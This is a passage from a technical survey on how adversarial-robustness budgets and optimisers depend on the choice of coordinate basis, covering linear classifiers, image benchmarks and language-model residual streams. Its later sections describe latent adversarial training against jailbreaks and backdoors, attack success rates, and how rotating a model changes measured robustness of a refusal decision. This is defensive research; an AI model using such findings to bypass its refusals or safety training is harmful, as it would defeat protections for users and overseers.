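The guarantee applies to the coordinates the optimiser uses. Coordinate descent on DCT coefficients produces the linear classifier most robust to l_∞ changes of those coefficients, but that classifier may be a poor choice against l_∞ changes of pixels. Only gradient descent has the same guarantee in every orthonormal basis.

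On synthetic data, Faghri and colleagues found the predicted advantages, and the differences between methods grew with the number of coordinates per training example. They also prove that an explicit penalty on the l_1, l_2 or l_∞ norm of the weights has the same effect as its strength approaches zero. Unlike adversarial training, neither approach requires choosing ε in advance. But the corollary covers only linear classifiers and robustness on the training inputs.

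### Sparse and dense problems

For new inputs, the best norm to keep small also depends on how sparse the problem is, and the bounds that Tsilivis and colleagues derive make this precise. Let w* again be a weight vector that labels every input correctly, even after any l_∞ perturbation of size ε. If a classifier fits m training examples robustly with the smallest possible l_1 or l_2 norm, its robust error on new inputs is, up to constant factors and a term that depends only on m and the required confidence, at most

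$$\frac{\|w^*\|_1}{\sqrt m}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon\Big)\quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\|w^*\|_2}{\sqrt m}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\Big),$$

respectively. The table gives the size of each bound, without the factor 1/√m, when the nonzero entries of w* and the inputs are of order 1.

| w* | Inputs | Small l_1 norm | Small l_2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
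| k-sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

A small l_1 norm is better when w* is sparse and the inputs are dense, with or without an attacker. If both are sparse, the two bounds are similar at ε = 0, but the l_1 bound becomes much better as ε grows.

A rotation can turn one row into another. Moving from pixels to the DCT basis, for instance, makes photographs approximately sparse, along with any w* that consists of one cosine pattern. The entries change size as well as number, so one has to recompute the bounds from the norms. The l_2 bound contains only l_2 norms and is therefore the same in every basis. The l_1 bound is not. With d = 512 and k = 4, the attacker's contribution to it is 4ε before a random rotation and about 36ε afterwards, compared with 45ε for the l_2 bound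 in both cases. (The largest ε that w* itself can withstand also depends on the basis.)

Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 512 coordinates. They trained linear classifiers with coordinate descent, which favours a small l_1 norm, and with gradient descent. They also trained a "diagonal network", a linear classifier in which each weight is a difference of two squares, w_i = a_i² − b_i². Minimising the sum of the a_i² and b_i² is equivalent to minimising the l_1 norm of w, so gradient descent on this network tends to behave like coordinate descent. Gradient descent is equivariant under rotations of the parameters it trains, but the squares tie those parameters to the input axes.

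When w* had about four nonzero entries and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalised better than gradient descent even without an attacker. Adversarial training at a quarter of the largest feasible ε increased their advantage. When both w* and the inputs were dense, the three methods performed similarly without an attacker. But under adversarial training with few examples, the gap between training and test robustness differed by more than 20 percentage points between methods, and gradient descent did worst. The bounds had not predicted such a large difference.

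In the dense case, both w* and the inputs came from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, so the data had no preferred axes. The advantage of coordinate descent must therefore come from the match between its axes and those of the l_∞ budget, and it should largely disappear if the budget is defined in a randomly rotated basis.

The advantage also shrinks when ε is very large. At the largest ε for which robust separation is possible, every classifier that separates the perturbed training inputs has maximum margin in every norm, so the choice of optimiser does not matter. The more robust classifier could also be less accurate on unperturbed inputs. In the dense problem at half the largest ε, coordinate descent generalised better under attack, but gradient descent generalised better to unperturbed inputs.

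### Budgets stretched along some directions

Gradient descent's indifference to rotation does not protect it against budgets of other shapes. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study a predictor w·x of a number w₀·x, where x is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ and training data are unlimited. If the attacker may change x by up to r in some norm, the expected squared error is

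$$\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma^2+r^2\|w\|_*^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;r\,\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma\|w\|_*,$$

where ‖v‖_Σ is √(vᵀΣv) and ‖w‖_* is the dual of the attack norm. The formula follows because the ordinary error is a Gaussian number with standard deviation ‖w − w₀‖_Σ, and the attacker adds r‖w‖_* in whichever direction makes it worse.

Gradient descent from zero, with very small steps, follows the path

$$w(t)=\big(I-e^{-t\Sigma}\big)w_0 .$$

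If gradient descent runs to the end, it reaches w₀, which is perfect without an attacker but may be far from the best choice with one. Stopping early leaves the weights smaller. For l_2 attacks of any size, some point on the path has an error within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest possible, and if Σ is the identity, the best point on the path is optimal. These results hold in every orthonormal basis.

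Now suppose that the budget is an ellipse, given by δᵀBδ ≤ r² for a positive definite matrix B. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a two-dimensional example with Σ the identity in which

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1/m&0\\0&m\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_0=\big(1/\sqrt m,\;1\big).$$

For m = 100 and r = 1, the attacker can change the first coordinate by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1. A good predictor ignores the first coordinate, which contributes little to the answer, and uses the second. The weights (0, 1) do this, and their expected squared error under attack is 0.036. Gradient descent shrinks both weights of w₀ by the same factor at each step along its path, and its lowest error under attack is about 0.91. As m grows, the ratio of the two errors grows without limit.

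Rotating the data would not help, since gradient descent would return the same predictor in the new coordinates. But stretching the data by replacing x with B^{1/2}x turns the ellipse into an ordinary l_2 ball, and early stopping is again within a factor of 1.69 of the optimum. In the example, this divides the first coordinate by 10 and multiplies the second by 10. Gradient descent then learns the useful second weight quickly and the risky first one slowly, so training can stop after it learns the second weight and before it learns much of the first.

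No linear map turns an l_∞ cube into an l_2 ball, except in one dimension, so this repair does not carry over directly. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the whole gradient-descent path can be arbitrarily far from optimal under l_∞ attacks in high dimensions, even when Σ is the identity. They also prove that gradient descent is near-optimal when w₀ is dense, meaning that ‖w₀‖₁ is at least a fixed fraction c of √d‖w₀‖₂. A random rotation makes almost any w₀ dense, with c about 0.80. Their bound then gives a factor of about 1.75, so when Σ is the identity, gradient descent is near-optimal in nearly every basis.

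The rotation closes the gap between gradient descent and the competing algorithm because the latter can no longer concentrate its weights on a few coordinates, not because gradient descent becomes more robust. In the l_∞ example, r√d tends to infinity, and after a random rotation even the best predictor can do little better than always predicting zero.

Scetbon and Dohmatob give a more general solution for cases where the trainer knows the attack norm. They estimate w₀ and Σ from the data and then minimise ‖w − w₀‖_Σ + r‖w‖_*. Apart from estimation error, the result is within a factor of 1.12 of optimal for any norm. For l_∞ attacks and uncorrelated inputs, the method shrinks each weight towards zero and removes the small ones, much as l_∞ adversarial training did in the four-dimensional example, so a trainer who used the wrong basis would remove the wrong weights.

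### Reversing the frequencies of images

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) partially tested equivariance in image networks. They computed each image's DCT coefficients, reversed their order horizontally and vertically, and transformed the result back into pixels. This orthonormal transformation swaps low and high frequencies. They then trained networks on the altered images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

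The margin here is a test image's l_2 robust radius, measured within blocks of frequencies running from low to high. On ordinary MNIST and ImageNet images, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. With a rotation-equivariant learner, reversing the order of the frequencies in the data would exactly reverse the curve of margin against frequency, apart from variation between runs. On both data sets the curve reversed, but not exactly. On CIFAR-10 the margins were already fairly even across frequencies, so the effect was hard to see.

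Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the data, not just the architecture, determine where a network is vulnerable, and the experiment supports this well. The imperfect mirroring also suggests that the change of basis affects how convolutional networks learn, although some of the mismatch could be ordinary variation between training runs.

Frequency reversal is a gentle test. In one dimension, it replaces the cosine pattern with index k by

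$$(-1)^n\,\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi(k+1)(2n+1)}{2d}\Big),$$

a wave of nearly the same frequency whose sign alternates from one pixel n to the next. Some of the relation between neighbouring pixels therefore survives, and a small filter can partly adapt by alternating the signs of its own weights. A random rotation would destroy that relation and probably change the margins much more.

In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 DCT frequencies. A network trained on these filtered images had large margins at high frequencies, yet lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on unfiltered test images. A network trained on the unfiltered images classified only 27.45% of filtered images correctly, so it had been relying on the high frequencies.

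They also trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers on 100-dimensional synthetic data in which a single direction revealed the label. To avoid favouring the coordinate axes, they first multiplied the data by a random orthonormal matrix. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 across all directions perpendicular to it. The proof of equivariance implies that this step was unnecessary for a network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from Gaussian initial weights.

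### Optimisers and the robustness of networks

Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 2 and 7 on small subsets of MNIST, using either gradient descent or sign gradient descent. Without an attacker, the two optimisers gave similar test accuracy. Under l_∞ adversarial training with ε = 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but robust accuracy on test images was higher with sign gradient descent, by an average of 4.11 percentage points over three runs. Sign gradient descent also avoided the late decline in robust test accuracy seen with gradient descent.

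The pairing of optimisers and attacks for linear classifiers would suggest the opposite, since sign steps there favour robustness to l_1 attacks. With convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did do better, most clearly with few training images and large ε. The choice of optimiser evidently matters for l_∞ robustness, but the linear theory does not predict which optimiser will do better in a network. Three runs per setting on subsets of MNIST are also limited evidence for general claims.

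*Understanding the Robustness Difference between Stochastic Gradient Descent and Adaptive Gradient Methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared SGD with Adam and similar optimisers on image data sets. Ordinary accuracy differed little, but the networks trained with SGD were far more robust to perturbed inputs. The paper's explanation is that the adaptive methods made networks sensitive to frequencies that contribute almost nothing to correct classification. This can happen with a sign step, which changes a weight with a tiny gradient as much as one with a large gradient. In the four-dimensional example, the sign step gave the coordinate equal to 0.1 the same weight as the one equal to 0.3.

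An optimiser can rescale gradients without depending on the input axes. Muon, which Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, replaces a layer's gradient matrix G with approximately (GGᵀ)^{−1/2}G. If the inputs rotate, G becomes GQᵀ but GGᵀ stays the same, so the update is also multiplied by Qᵀ, as in the proof for gradient descent. In practice, however, Adam usually trains the input layer, which is where a rotation of the inputs matters.

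## Language-model activations, whose axes can be rotated freely

Images come with pixel axes, and rotating those axes before training can change what a network learns. The vectors inside a language model have no externally given axes. Anyone who has the weights can rotate these vectors after training without changing the model's output, so robustness scores measured under an l_∞ bound on the vectors can differ between two versions of effectively the same model.

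### Embeddings and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table called the embedding matrix. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each vector then passes through a series of blocks. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token on its own. Each block adds an update to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, a matrix called the head turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 coordinates per token.

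A block uses one matrix to read from the stream and another to write to it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the stream and adjust these matrices without changing the function the model computes. They use this to compress models by rotating the stream so that some coordinates matter little, then deleting those coordinates.

In the column notation of *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), with normalisation included, a block turns the stream x into

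$$y=x+W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\Big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|_2}\Big).$$

Dividing by the length of x is the normalisation step, α holds a learned gain for each coordinate, and σ stands for everything nonlinear in the block. The gains treat each axis differently, so the first step is to fold them into the reading matrix, which becomes W = W_in diag(α). Now let Q be any orthonormal matrix, and replace x with Qx, W with WQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. Since Qx is as long as x, the new block computes

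$$Qx+QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\Big(WQ^{\mathsf T}\frac{Qx}{\|Qx\|_2}\Big)=Qy .$$

The nonlinear part receives the same numbers as before, and the output is the old output rotated. All blocks add to the same stream, so they must all use the same Q. Multiplying every embedding by Q applies the rotation, and multiplying the head by Qᵀ undoes it.

Many older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves the outputs unchanged but can reduce robustness. In the original model, an attacker gains nothing by adding the same number to every coordinate, because the next LayerNorm subtracts it. The converted model no longer does this, so even its l_2 radius can be smaller. Llama models don't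 have this problem because they never subtract the average.

### Identical outputs, different scores

Suppose a stream has two coordinates and holds x = (2, 1) just before the final normalisation. Let u = (3, 4) be the head's weights for a token that begins a refusal minus its weights for one that begins a compliant answer. The model refuses because u·x = 10 is positive, and dividing by the length of x does not change the sign. A second copy of the model uses the rotation

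$$Q=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\-4&3\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns x into (2, −1) and u into (5, 0). The score is still 10.

| Budget on the final activation | Robust radius, first copy | Robust radius, second copy |
|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 1.43 | 2 |
| l_2 | 2 | 2 |
| l_1 | 2.5 | 2 |

An attacker with an l_∞ budget of 1.7 can make the first copy comply by lowering both coordinates, but cannot make the second copy comply. In Llama 2 7B, the l_∞ radii of two such copies could differ by a factor of up to 64, the square root of its activation dimension, 4,096. An l_2 bound on each token's vector gives both copies the same score, because every token's perturbation rotates by the same Q.

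Someone who can only type text has no access to these vectors, and any prompt that fools one copy also fools the other, so success rates for text attacks don't depend on the basis. The basis does matter for budgets on embeddings and activations, which researchers mostly use in training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that this training aims for robustness to failures developers have not foreseen, rather than to attackers who can edit activations.

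### Budgets in adversarial training

Searching for harmful prompts during training is slow because text is discrete. Perturbing the embeddings instead allows gradient methods such as PGD. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) put an l_2 ball around each token embedding and state its radius as a fraction of the model's average embedding length. The main text gives 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma and Phi-3-mini. But the appendix lists 0.3 for both smaller models under the main training method, so those two results are hard to place on a common scale.

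Latent adversarial training perturbs the residual stream further inside the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) set a separate l_2 bound at each of four layers and perturbed only the activations at prompt tokens. They used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 to train against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to remove backdoors (hidden triggers for harmful behaviour). They chose the radius by trying several values.

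Two 2026 papers give explicit numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* includes a version of latent adversarial training with an absolute l_2 radius of 6.0. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* trains GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, against perturbed embeddings.

| Work | Where the perturbation enters | l_2 radius |
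|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Token embeddings | 0.05 to 0.3 of the average embedding length |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Stream at four layers | Selected by a parameter sweep |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 |
| *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* | Token embeddings, before position information | 0.05, 0.075 or 0.10 of the average embedding length |

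All four use the l_2 norm, so rotating the stream would not change their budgets. *MixAT* (2025) defines its embedding perturbations for a general l_p ball, which rotation can change if p is not 2.

Only the relative radii in the table are comparable. A relative radius of 0.05 is about the same fraction of a typical embedding for Llama 2 as for GPT-2 Small, although the GPT-2 paper averages over the tokens in each small training batch, which gives common tokens more weight. Perturbations of the same relative size may still be harder to resist in one model than in another.

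The effect of an absolute radius such as 6.0 also depends on the scale of the stream. Doubling every embedding and every writing matrix doubles the whole stream, but the normalisation steps cancel the factor of two, so the outputs stay the same. A radius of 6.0 is then half as large relative to the stream. An l_2 radius defined relative to the stream's size is unaffected by this rescaling, and rotation changes neither kind of radius. The stream also tends to grow from layer to layer as blocks add to it, so 6.0 is a smaller relative change at layer 24 than at the embeddings. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget hazardous knowledge, they needed a smaller radius for attacks at an earlier layer, because otherwise the model failed to unlearn.

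The size of the allowed perturbation also depends on whether the bound applies to each token or to the whole prompt. An l_2 bound of ε on each of 100 tokens allows a total l_2 norm of up to 10ε.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, bound each token's perturbation in l_2 norm and study why training on perturbed embeddings helps against text attacks. For a simplified linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack. This error bound falls as the training radius grows, and it depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. Based on this result, they added a penalty on the variance of the singular values, which improved the trade-off between robustness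 and usefulness in six real language models. Rotating the stream doesn't change the singular values, but rescaling it does, so the strength of the penalty, like an absolute radius, depends on the model's scale.

### The search can still depend on the axes

Even with an l_2 budget, the search for a perturbation can depend on the basis. The update rule in Xhonneux and colleagues moves each embedding coordinate by the sign of its gradient. Scaled to length ε, such a step has a first-order gain of ε‖g‖₁/√d, compared with ε‖g‖₂ for a step along the gradient g. The sign step achieves about 80% of the best possible gain in a randomly rotated basis, but it can achieve much less in a basis where the gradient is sparse. Two copies of a model in different bases could therefore get different measured scores under the same l_2 budget, until the search runs long enough for the difference to disappear.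 The GPT-2 experiments avoid this by stepping along the gradient, scaled for each token.

Clipping can also make an attack depend on the choice of axes. Casper and colleagues clip perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the current batch. This confines the attack to a box aligned with the stored coordinates, as the pixel range does for an image. If a few coordinates are very large, a rotation that spreads their magnitude across other coordinates also changes the box.

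Training also depends on the basis. Most of this work updates the weights with variants of Adam, which is not rotation-equivariant, so adversarially training two rotated copies of a model can produce different models even if the budget and search are identical.

The training does work in the models' original basis. Sheshadri and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B through the prompt or the start of the reply. The average success rate was 20% for the original model, 6% after ordinary refusal training, and 2% after refusal training with perturbations to embeddings and activations. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the gains carried over less evenly. The success rate of one automated attack on Zephyr fell from 75% to 5%, while that of another on Mistral fell only from 90% to 77.5%. They used only 40 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

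### Trained models do favour some axes

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) shows that the stream's coordinates don't look like random directions, even though its axes are arbitrary in theory. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates in which some activation exceeded 6 in absolute value.

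They also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for Gaussian numbers and about d/k for a d-dimensional vector with k nonzero coordinates of equal size and random sign. The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a normalisation that is the same in every orthonormal basis, but the outliers remained. They also considered rounding errors in computer arithmetic, since a model might benefit from keeping large and small numbers in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than the variation between training runs, and models trained with random rotations built in between the stream and the blocks performed as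 well as the original.

That left Adam as the main suspected cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it. Later work supports this explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces the outliers to Adam's running averages and, to prevent them, proposes a version of the optimiser that computes those averages in a rotated basis. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose past 100 with Adam but stayed much lower with SGD.

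Engineers already rotate models to remove these outliers. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) stores weights and activations in four bits, which allows only about 15 different values. It divides a token's largest absolute coordinate by 7 to get a step size, then rounds every coordinate to a multiple of that step. If one of 4,096 coordinates is 20 and the rest are 1 or −1, the step is 2.9 and all the small coordinates become zero. A random rotation lowers the largest coordinate to about 4 and the step to about 0.6, so rounding preserves much more of the vector.

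QuaRot uses a Hadamard matrix with random sign flips, folded into the weights as in *SliceGPT*, plus a few extra Hadamard transforms inside the blocks. These changes remove the outliers and, before rounding, leave the model's outputs unchanged. With QuaRot and simple rounding to four bits, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 8.37 (lower means better text prediction), compared with 5.47 at full precision and 83.12 for an earlier method without rotation. According to *DFRot* (2024), later methods train the rotation itself to make rounding less harmful.

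### Which axes should a budget use?

The outliers show that the trained axes are special, but that is a weak reason to define an l_∞ budget in them. If the outliers are a side effect of the optimiser, as the evidence suggests, the resulting robustness score depends partly on how Adam stores its running averages. A developer could also change the score without changing the model's behaviour, by releasing the rotated version.

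The evidence is also indirect, because Elhage and colleagues measured activations, while the effect of a rotation on an l_∞ radius depends on the gradient. A residual stream with huge outliers could have gradients spread evenly over its coordinates. Measuring the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ in a model before and after a QuaRot rotation would show how much the choice of basis matters, and would take little compute.

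Even if the axes were meaningful, allowing the same change in every coordinate would be odd. A change of 1 is 5% of an outlier coordinate of size 20 but 100% of a coordinate of size 1. Pixels share a common range, but Casper and colleagues note that each neuron may have its own distribution. They tried a normalised distance to account for this and found no clear difference in results. Normalising each coordinate separately corrects for scale, but the result still depends on the choice of coordinates.

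For rounding errors, an l_∞ bound on the stored coordinates is the right choice. Unless a value is clipped, four-bit rounding changes each coordinate by at most a fourteenth of the largest one, which is an l_∞ bound in the basis the hardware uses. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the pixel l_∞ norm for images in the same way. Rotating the stream changes the threat here because it changes the numbers that the hardware rounds.

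For other purposes, a budget can be defined along axes computed from the data. Sheshadri and colleagues call an ordinary l_p ball in activation space "arguably unnatural", because activations vary more in some directions than in others. In an experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they computed the principal components of the activations, rescaled them to equal variance and bounded the perturbation in those coordinates. Rotating the residual stream rotates its principal components too, so two copies of a model that differ only by a rotation get the same budget. This holds even for an l_∞ bound, as long as no two components have equal variance before rescaling. In the experiment, the model forgot less than with the ordinary l_2 budget but lost less of its general ability. They also restricted which weights could change, so the budget may not account for the whole difference.

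## Comparing published robustness scores across norms and bases

Public comparisons of image classifiers use pixel coordinates, which everyone already shares, unlike the coordinates of a residual stream. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. One track limits the l_∞ norm of the change to 8/255, and another limits its l_2 norm to 0.5. By Bunzel's count in July 2026, the l_∞ track had 98 robust networks and the l_2 track had 20, none of them published after 2024.

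In April 2026, WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images, led RobustBench's l_∞ track. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% is for the same network with an added operator, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's features. That score comes from AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks. An attack that uses a differentiable approximation of the operator lowers it to 73.10%, below the network's score without the operator. RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest known score, so the modified network is second.

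Even with the norm and basis fixed, small differences in the radius can affect the ranking. Seven entries use a radius of 0.031, or 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. One of them, in 68th place, falls from 88.22% accuracy on unaltered images to 52.86% under attack, an average loss of about 4.5 points for each 1/255. At that rate, increasing the radius to 8/255 would lower its score by about 0.4 points, enough to put it behind the 69th-place network, which uses 8/255 and scores 0.02 points lower.

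### Neither budget contains the other

For a CIFAR-10 image, the l_∞ budget is a cube in 3,072 dimensions with a half-width of 8/255, and the l_2 budget is a ball of radius 0.5. The cube's corners are 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, from the centre, far outside the ball. But the ball extends past the cube's faces, which are only 0.031 from the centre. An attacker with the l_2 budget can therefore change a single pixel value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the l_∞ budget allows. Because the budgets allow such different changes, a network's score under one does not imply its score under the other.

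The l_∞ cube of radius 8/255 and the l_2 ball of radius 0.5 extend about equally far in a random direction. The largest coordinate of a random unit vector is about 0.067, so a line from the center in that direction leaves the cube at a distance of about 0.47 and the ball at 0.5. But attackers choose directions that raise the loss. If the loss is roughly linear with gradient g, they can raise it by up to (8/255)‖g‖₁ within the cube and 0.5‖g‖₂ within the ball. The increase is larger within the cube when ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is above about 16. For a gradient in a random direction this ratio is about 44, which makes the increase within the cube nearly three times as large.

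Suppose that in some basis the gradient has fewer than about 254 nonzero coordinates, all of equal magnitude. The ratio of its l_1 norm to its l_2 norm is then below 16, and the l_2 ball is more damaging than the l_∞ ball defined in that basis. The choice of basis for the l_∞ bound can therefore change which of the two tests is stricter.

Robustness under one norm can rule out robustness under another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for l_∞ and l_1 in a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1. One input coordinate, x₀, usually equals y. Each of d other coordinates is Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean, αy/√d, so each alone gives little information about y, but together they give a lot.

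An l_∞ attacker with radius 2α/√d can shift all the weak coordinates so that they indicate the other class. An l_1 attacker with radius 2 can flip x₀. After either attack, x₀ indicates one class and the weak coordinates indicate the other. The classifier sees the same distribution of inputs in both cases, but the correct labels are opposite, so its error rates under the two attacks must add up to at least 100%.

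This conflict also depends on the basis. If d is 1,024 and α is 4, the l_∞ radius is 0.25. Applying the Hadamard transform to the weak coordinates makes their scaled sum a single coordinate with mean 4y and variance 1. With the same two radii in the new basis, the l_∞ attacker can shift this coordinate by 0.25 and the l_1 attacker by 2. A classifier that uses only the sign of this coordinate has an error rate of about 0.01% under the l_∞ attack and 2.3% under the l_1 attack.

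Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict on real images in the pixel basis. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a network trained against several kinds of attack was usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate against each kind than a network trained against that kind alone.

### JPEG coefficients and calibrated radii

Comparing budgets this different requires a rule for choosing their radii. Kang, Sun and colleagues calibrated each attack by how well adversarial training can resist it (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). They used eight attacks: l_∞, l_2 and l_1 bounds on pixels, an l_∞ bound on JPEG coefficients, elastic deformation, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise. They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one attack at one strength.

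For attack A at radius ε, let ATA(A, ε) be the highest accuracy that any network trained against A achieves. For each attack, Kang and colleagues chose six radii whose ATA values roughly match those of pixel l_∞ attacks at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, on a scale from 0 to 255. A network M then receives the score

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},$$

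where Acc is its accuracy under attack. A score of 100 means that M does as well on average as networks trained against that attack.

The group's code page, *advex-uar*, also gives calibrated radii for l_2 and l_1 bounds on JPEG coefficients. The fourth radius of each attack was as follows.

| Norm | Radius on pixels | Best accuracy | Radius on JPEG coefficients | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
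| l_∞ | 8 | 66.9% | 0.5 | 72.8% |
| l_2 | 1,200 | 72.6% | 64 | 72.3% |
| l_1 | 153,000 | 68.9% | 16,384 | 67.1% |

These accuracies are not comparable with RobustBench scores because the attacker had to make the network choose a particular, randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

The l_2 row shows that JPEG coding is not an orthonormal change of basis. If it were, equal l_2 radii would be equally hard to resist, but the pixel radius is almost nineteen times the JPEG radius. A constant scale factor doesn't explain the difference either, because the two accuracies would then remain close as both radii doubled, apart from imperfections in training and attack. Doubling the radii once gives accuracies of 59.1% on pixels and 47.5% on JPEG coefficients, and doubling them again gives 19.9% and 3.4%.

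The DCT is the only orthonormal step in JPEG encoding. The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, which changes lengths and angles. It usually then stores the colour channels at a lower resolution, which discards information. It applies the DCT to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, divides each coefficient by a step size, and rounds the result, which also discards information. The step sizes differ between frequencies, so equal changes to two JPEG coefficients can be unequal changes to the picture. High frequencies generally have larger steps because people notice errors in them less.

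Kang and colleagues define the l_∞ version of the budget as

$$\|\mathrm{JPEG}(x)-\mathrm{JPEG}(x')\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

A network's score under this attack therefore combines the effects of changing the basis and of allowing larger changes at some frequencies than at others. Measuring the effect of the basis alone would require an orthonormal DCT without the other steps.

### Ways of matching radii

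Different matching rules can give very different radii. The table below shows the l_2 radius that corresponds to a pixel l_∞ radius of 8/255 under five rules, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The equal-difficulty radius is an interpolation between radii calibrated by Kang and colleagues, and the others follow from geometry.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ε | 0.031 | 0.031 |
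| Equal volume | 0.84 | 5.9 |
| Equal difficulty | about 1.0 | about 6.3 |
| Equal first-order gain, for a gradient in a random direction | 1.39 | 9.7 |
| Equal l_2 reach | 1.74 | 12.2 |

Using the same ε for the l_∞ and l_2 norms is a poor way to compare them, because the l_2 ball touches the faces of the l_∞ cube but, in high dimensions, misses nearly all of its volume. Matching the largest l_2 distance each attacker can reach overcorrects, because the l_2 ball then contains the whole cube and many other perturbations.

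RobustBench's l_2 radius of 0.5 is about half the l_2 radius that would be as difficult as an l_∞ radius of 8/255. In the calibration for CIFAR-10, the best accuracy was 71.3% at that l_∞ radius, and interpolation gives about 82% at an l_2 radius of 0.5. A higher score on the l_2 track therefore doesn't show that a network resists l_2 attacks unusually well.

Choosing a matching radius is simpler when the norm stays the same and only the basis changes. Rotating a cube changes neither its volume nor its l_2 reach, so matching by ε, volume or l_2 reach gives the same radius. The attacks can still differ in difficulty. In the training experiments by Awasthi and colleagues, the DCT-trained network did better against the DCT attack than the pixel-trained network did against the pixel attack, so matching by difficulty would require a larger radius for the DCT attack.

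Equal difficulty is useful for comparing defences, but it depends on the training method, the architecture and the strength of the attack, so the radii need recalibrating when any of these improves. If the attack is weak, the budget looks easy to resist and its calibrated radius will be too large. Calibration also hides real differences between budgets. If even the best networks fail on most images when perturbations are bounded in one basis, but succeed on most when they are bounded in another, a score relative to the best network could still be 100 in both.

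Someone who wants attacks to go unnoticed would match budgets by visibility instead, which requires human viewers. The 2023 revision of the ImageNet benchmark paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, takes a step towards this. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced the calibrated score with average accuracy under eight attacks, each at a fixed strength, and used a human study to check that people could still recognise what the attacked images showed. That is a weaker requirement than invisibility, and it doesn't make the eight attacks equally visible.

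### Are pixels the right axes?

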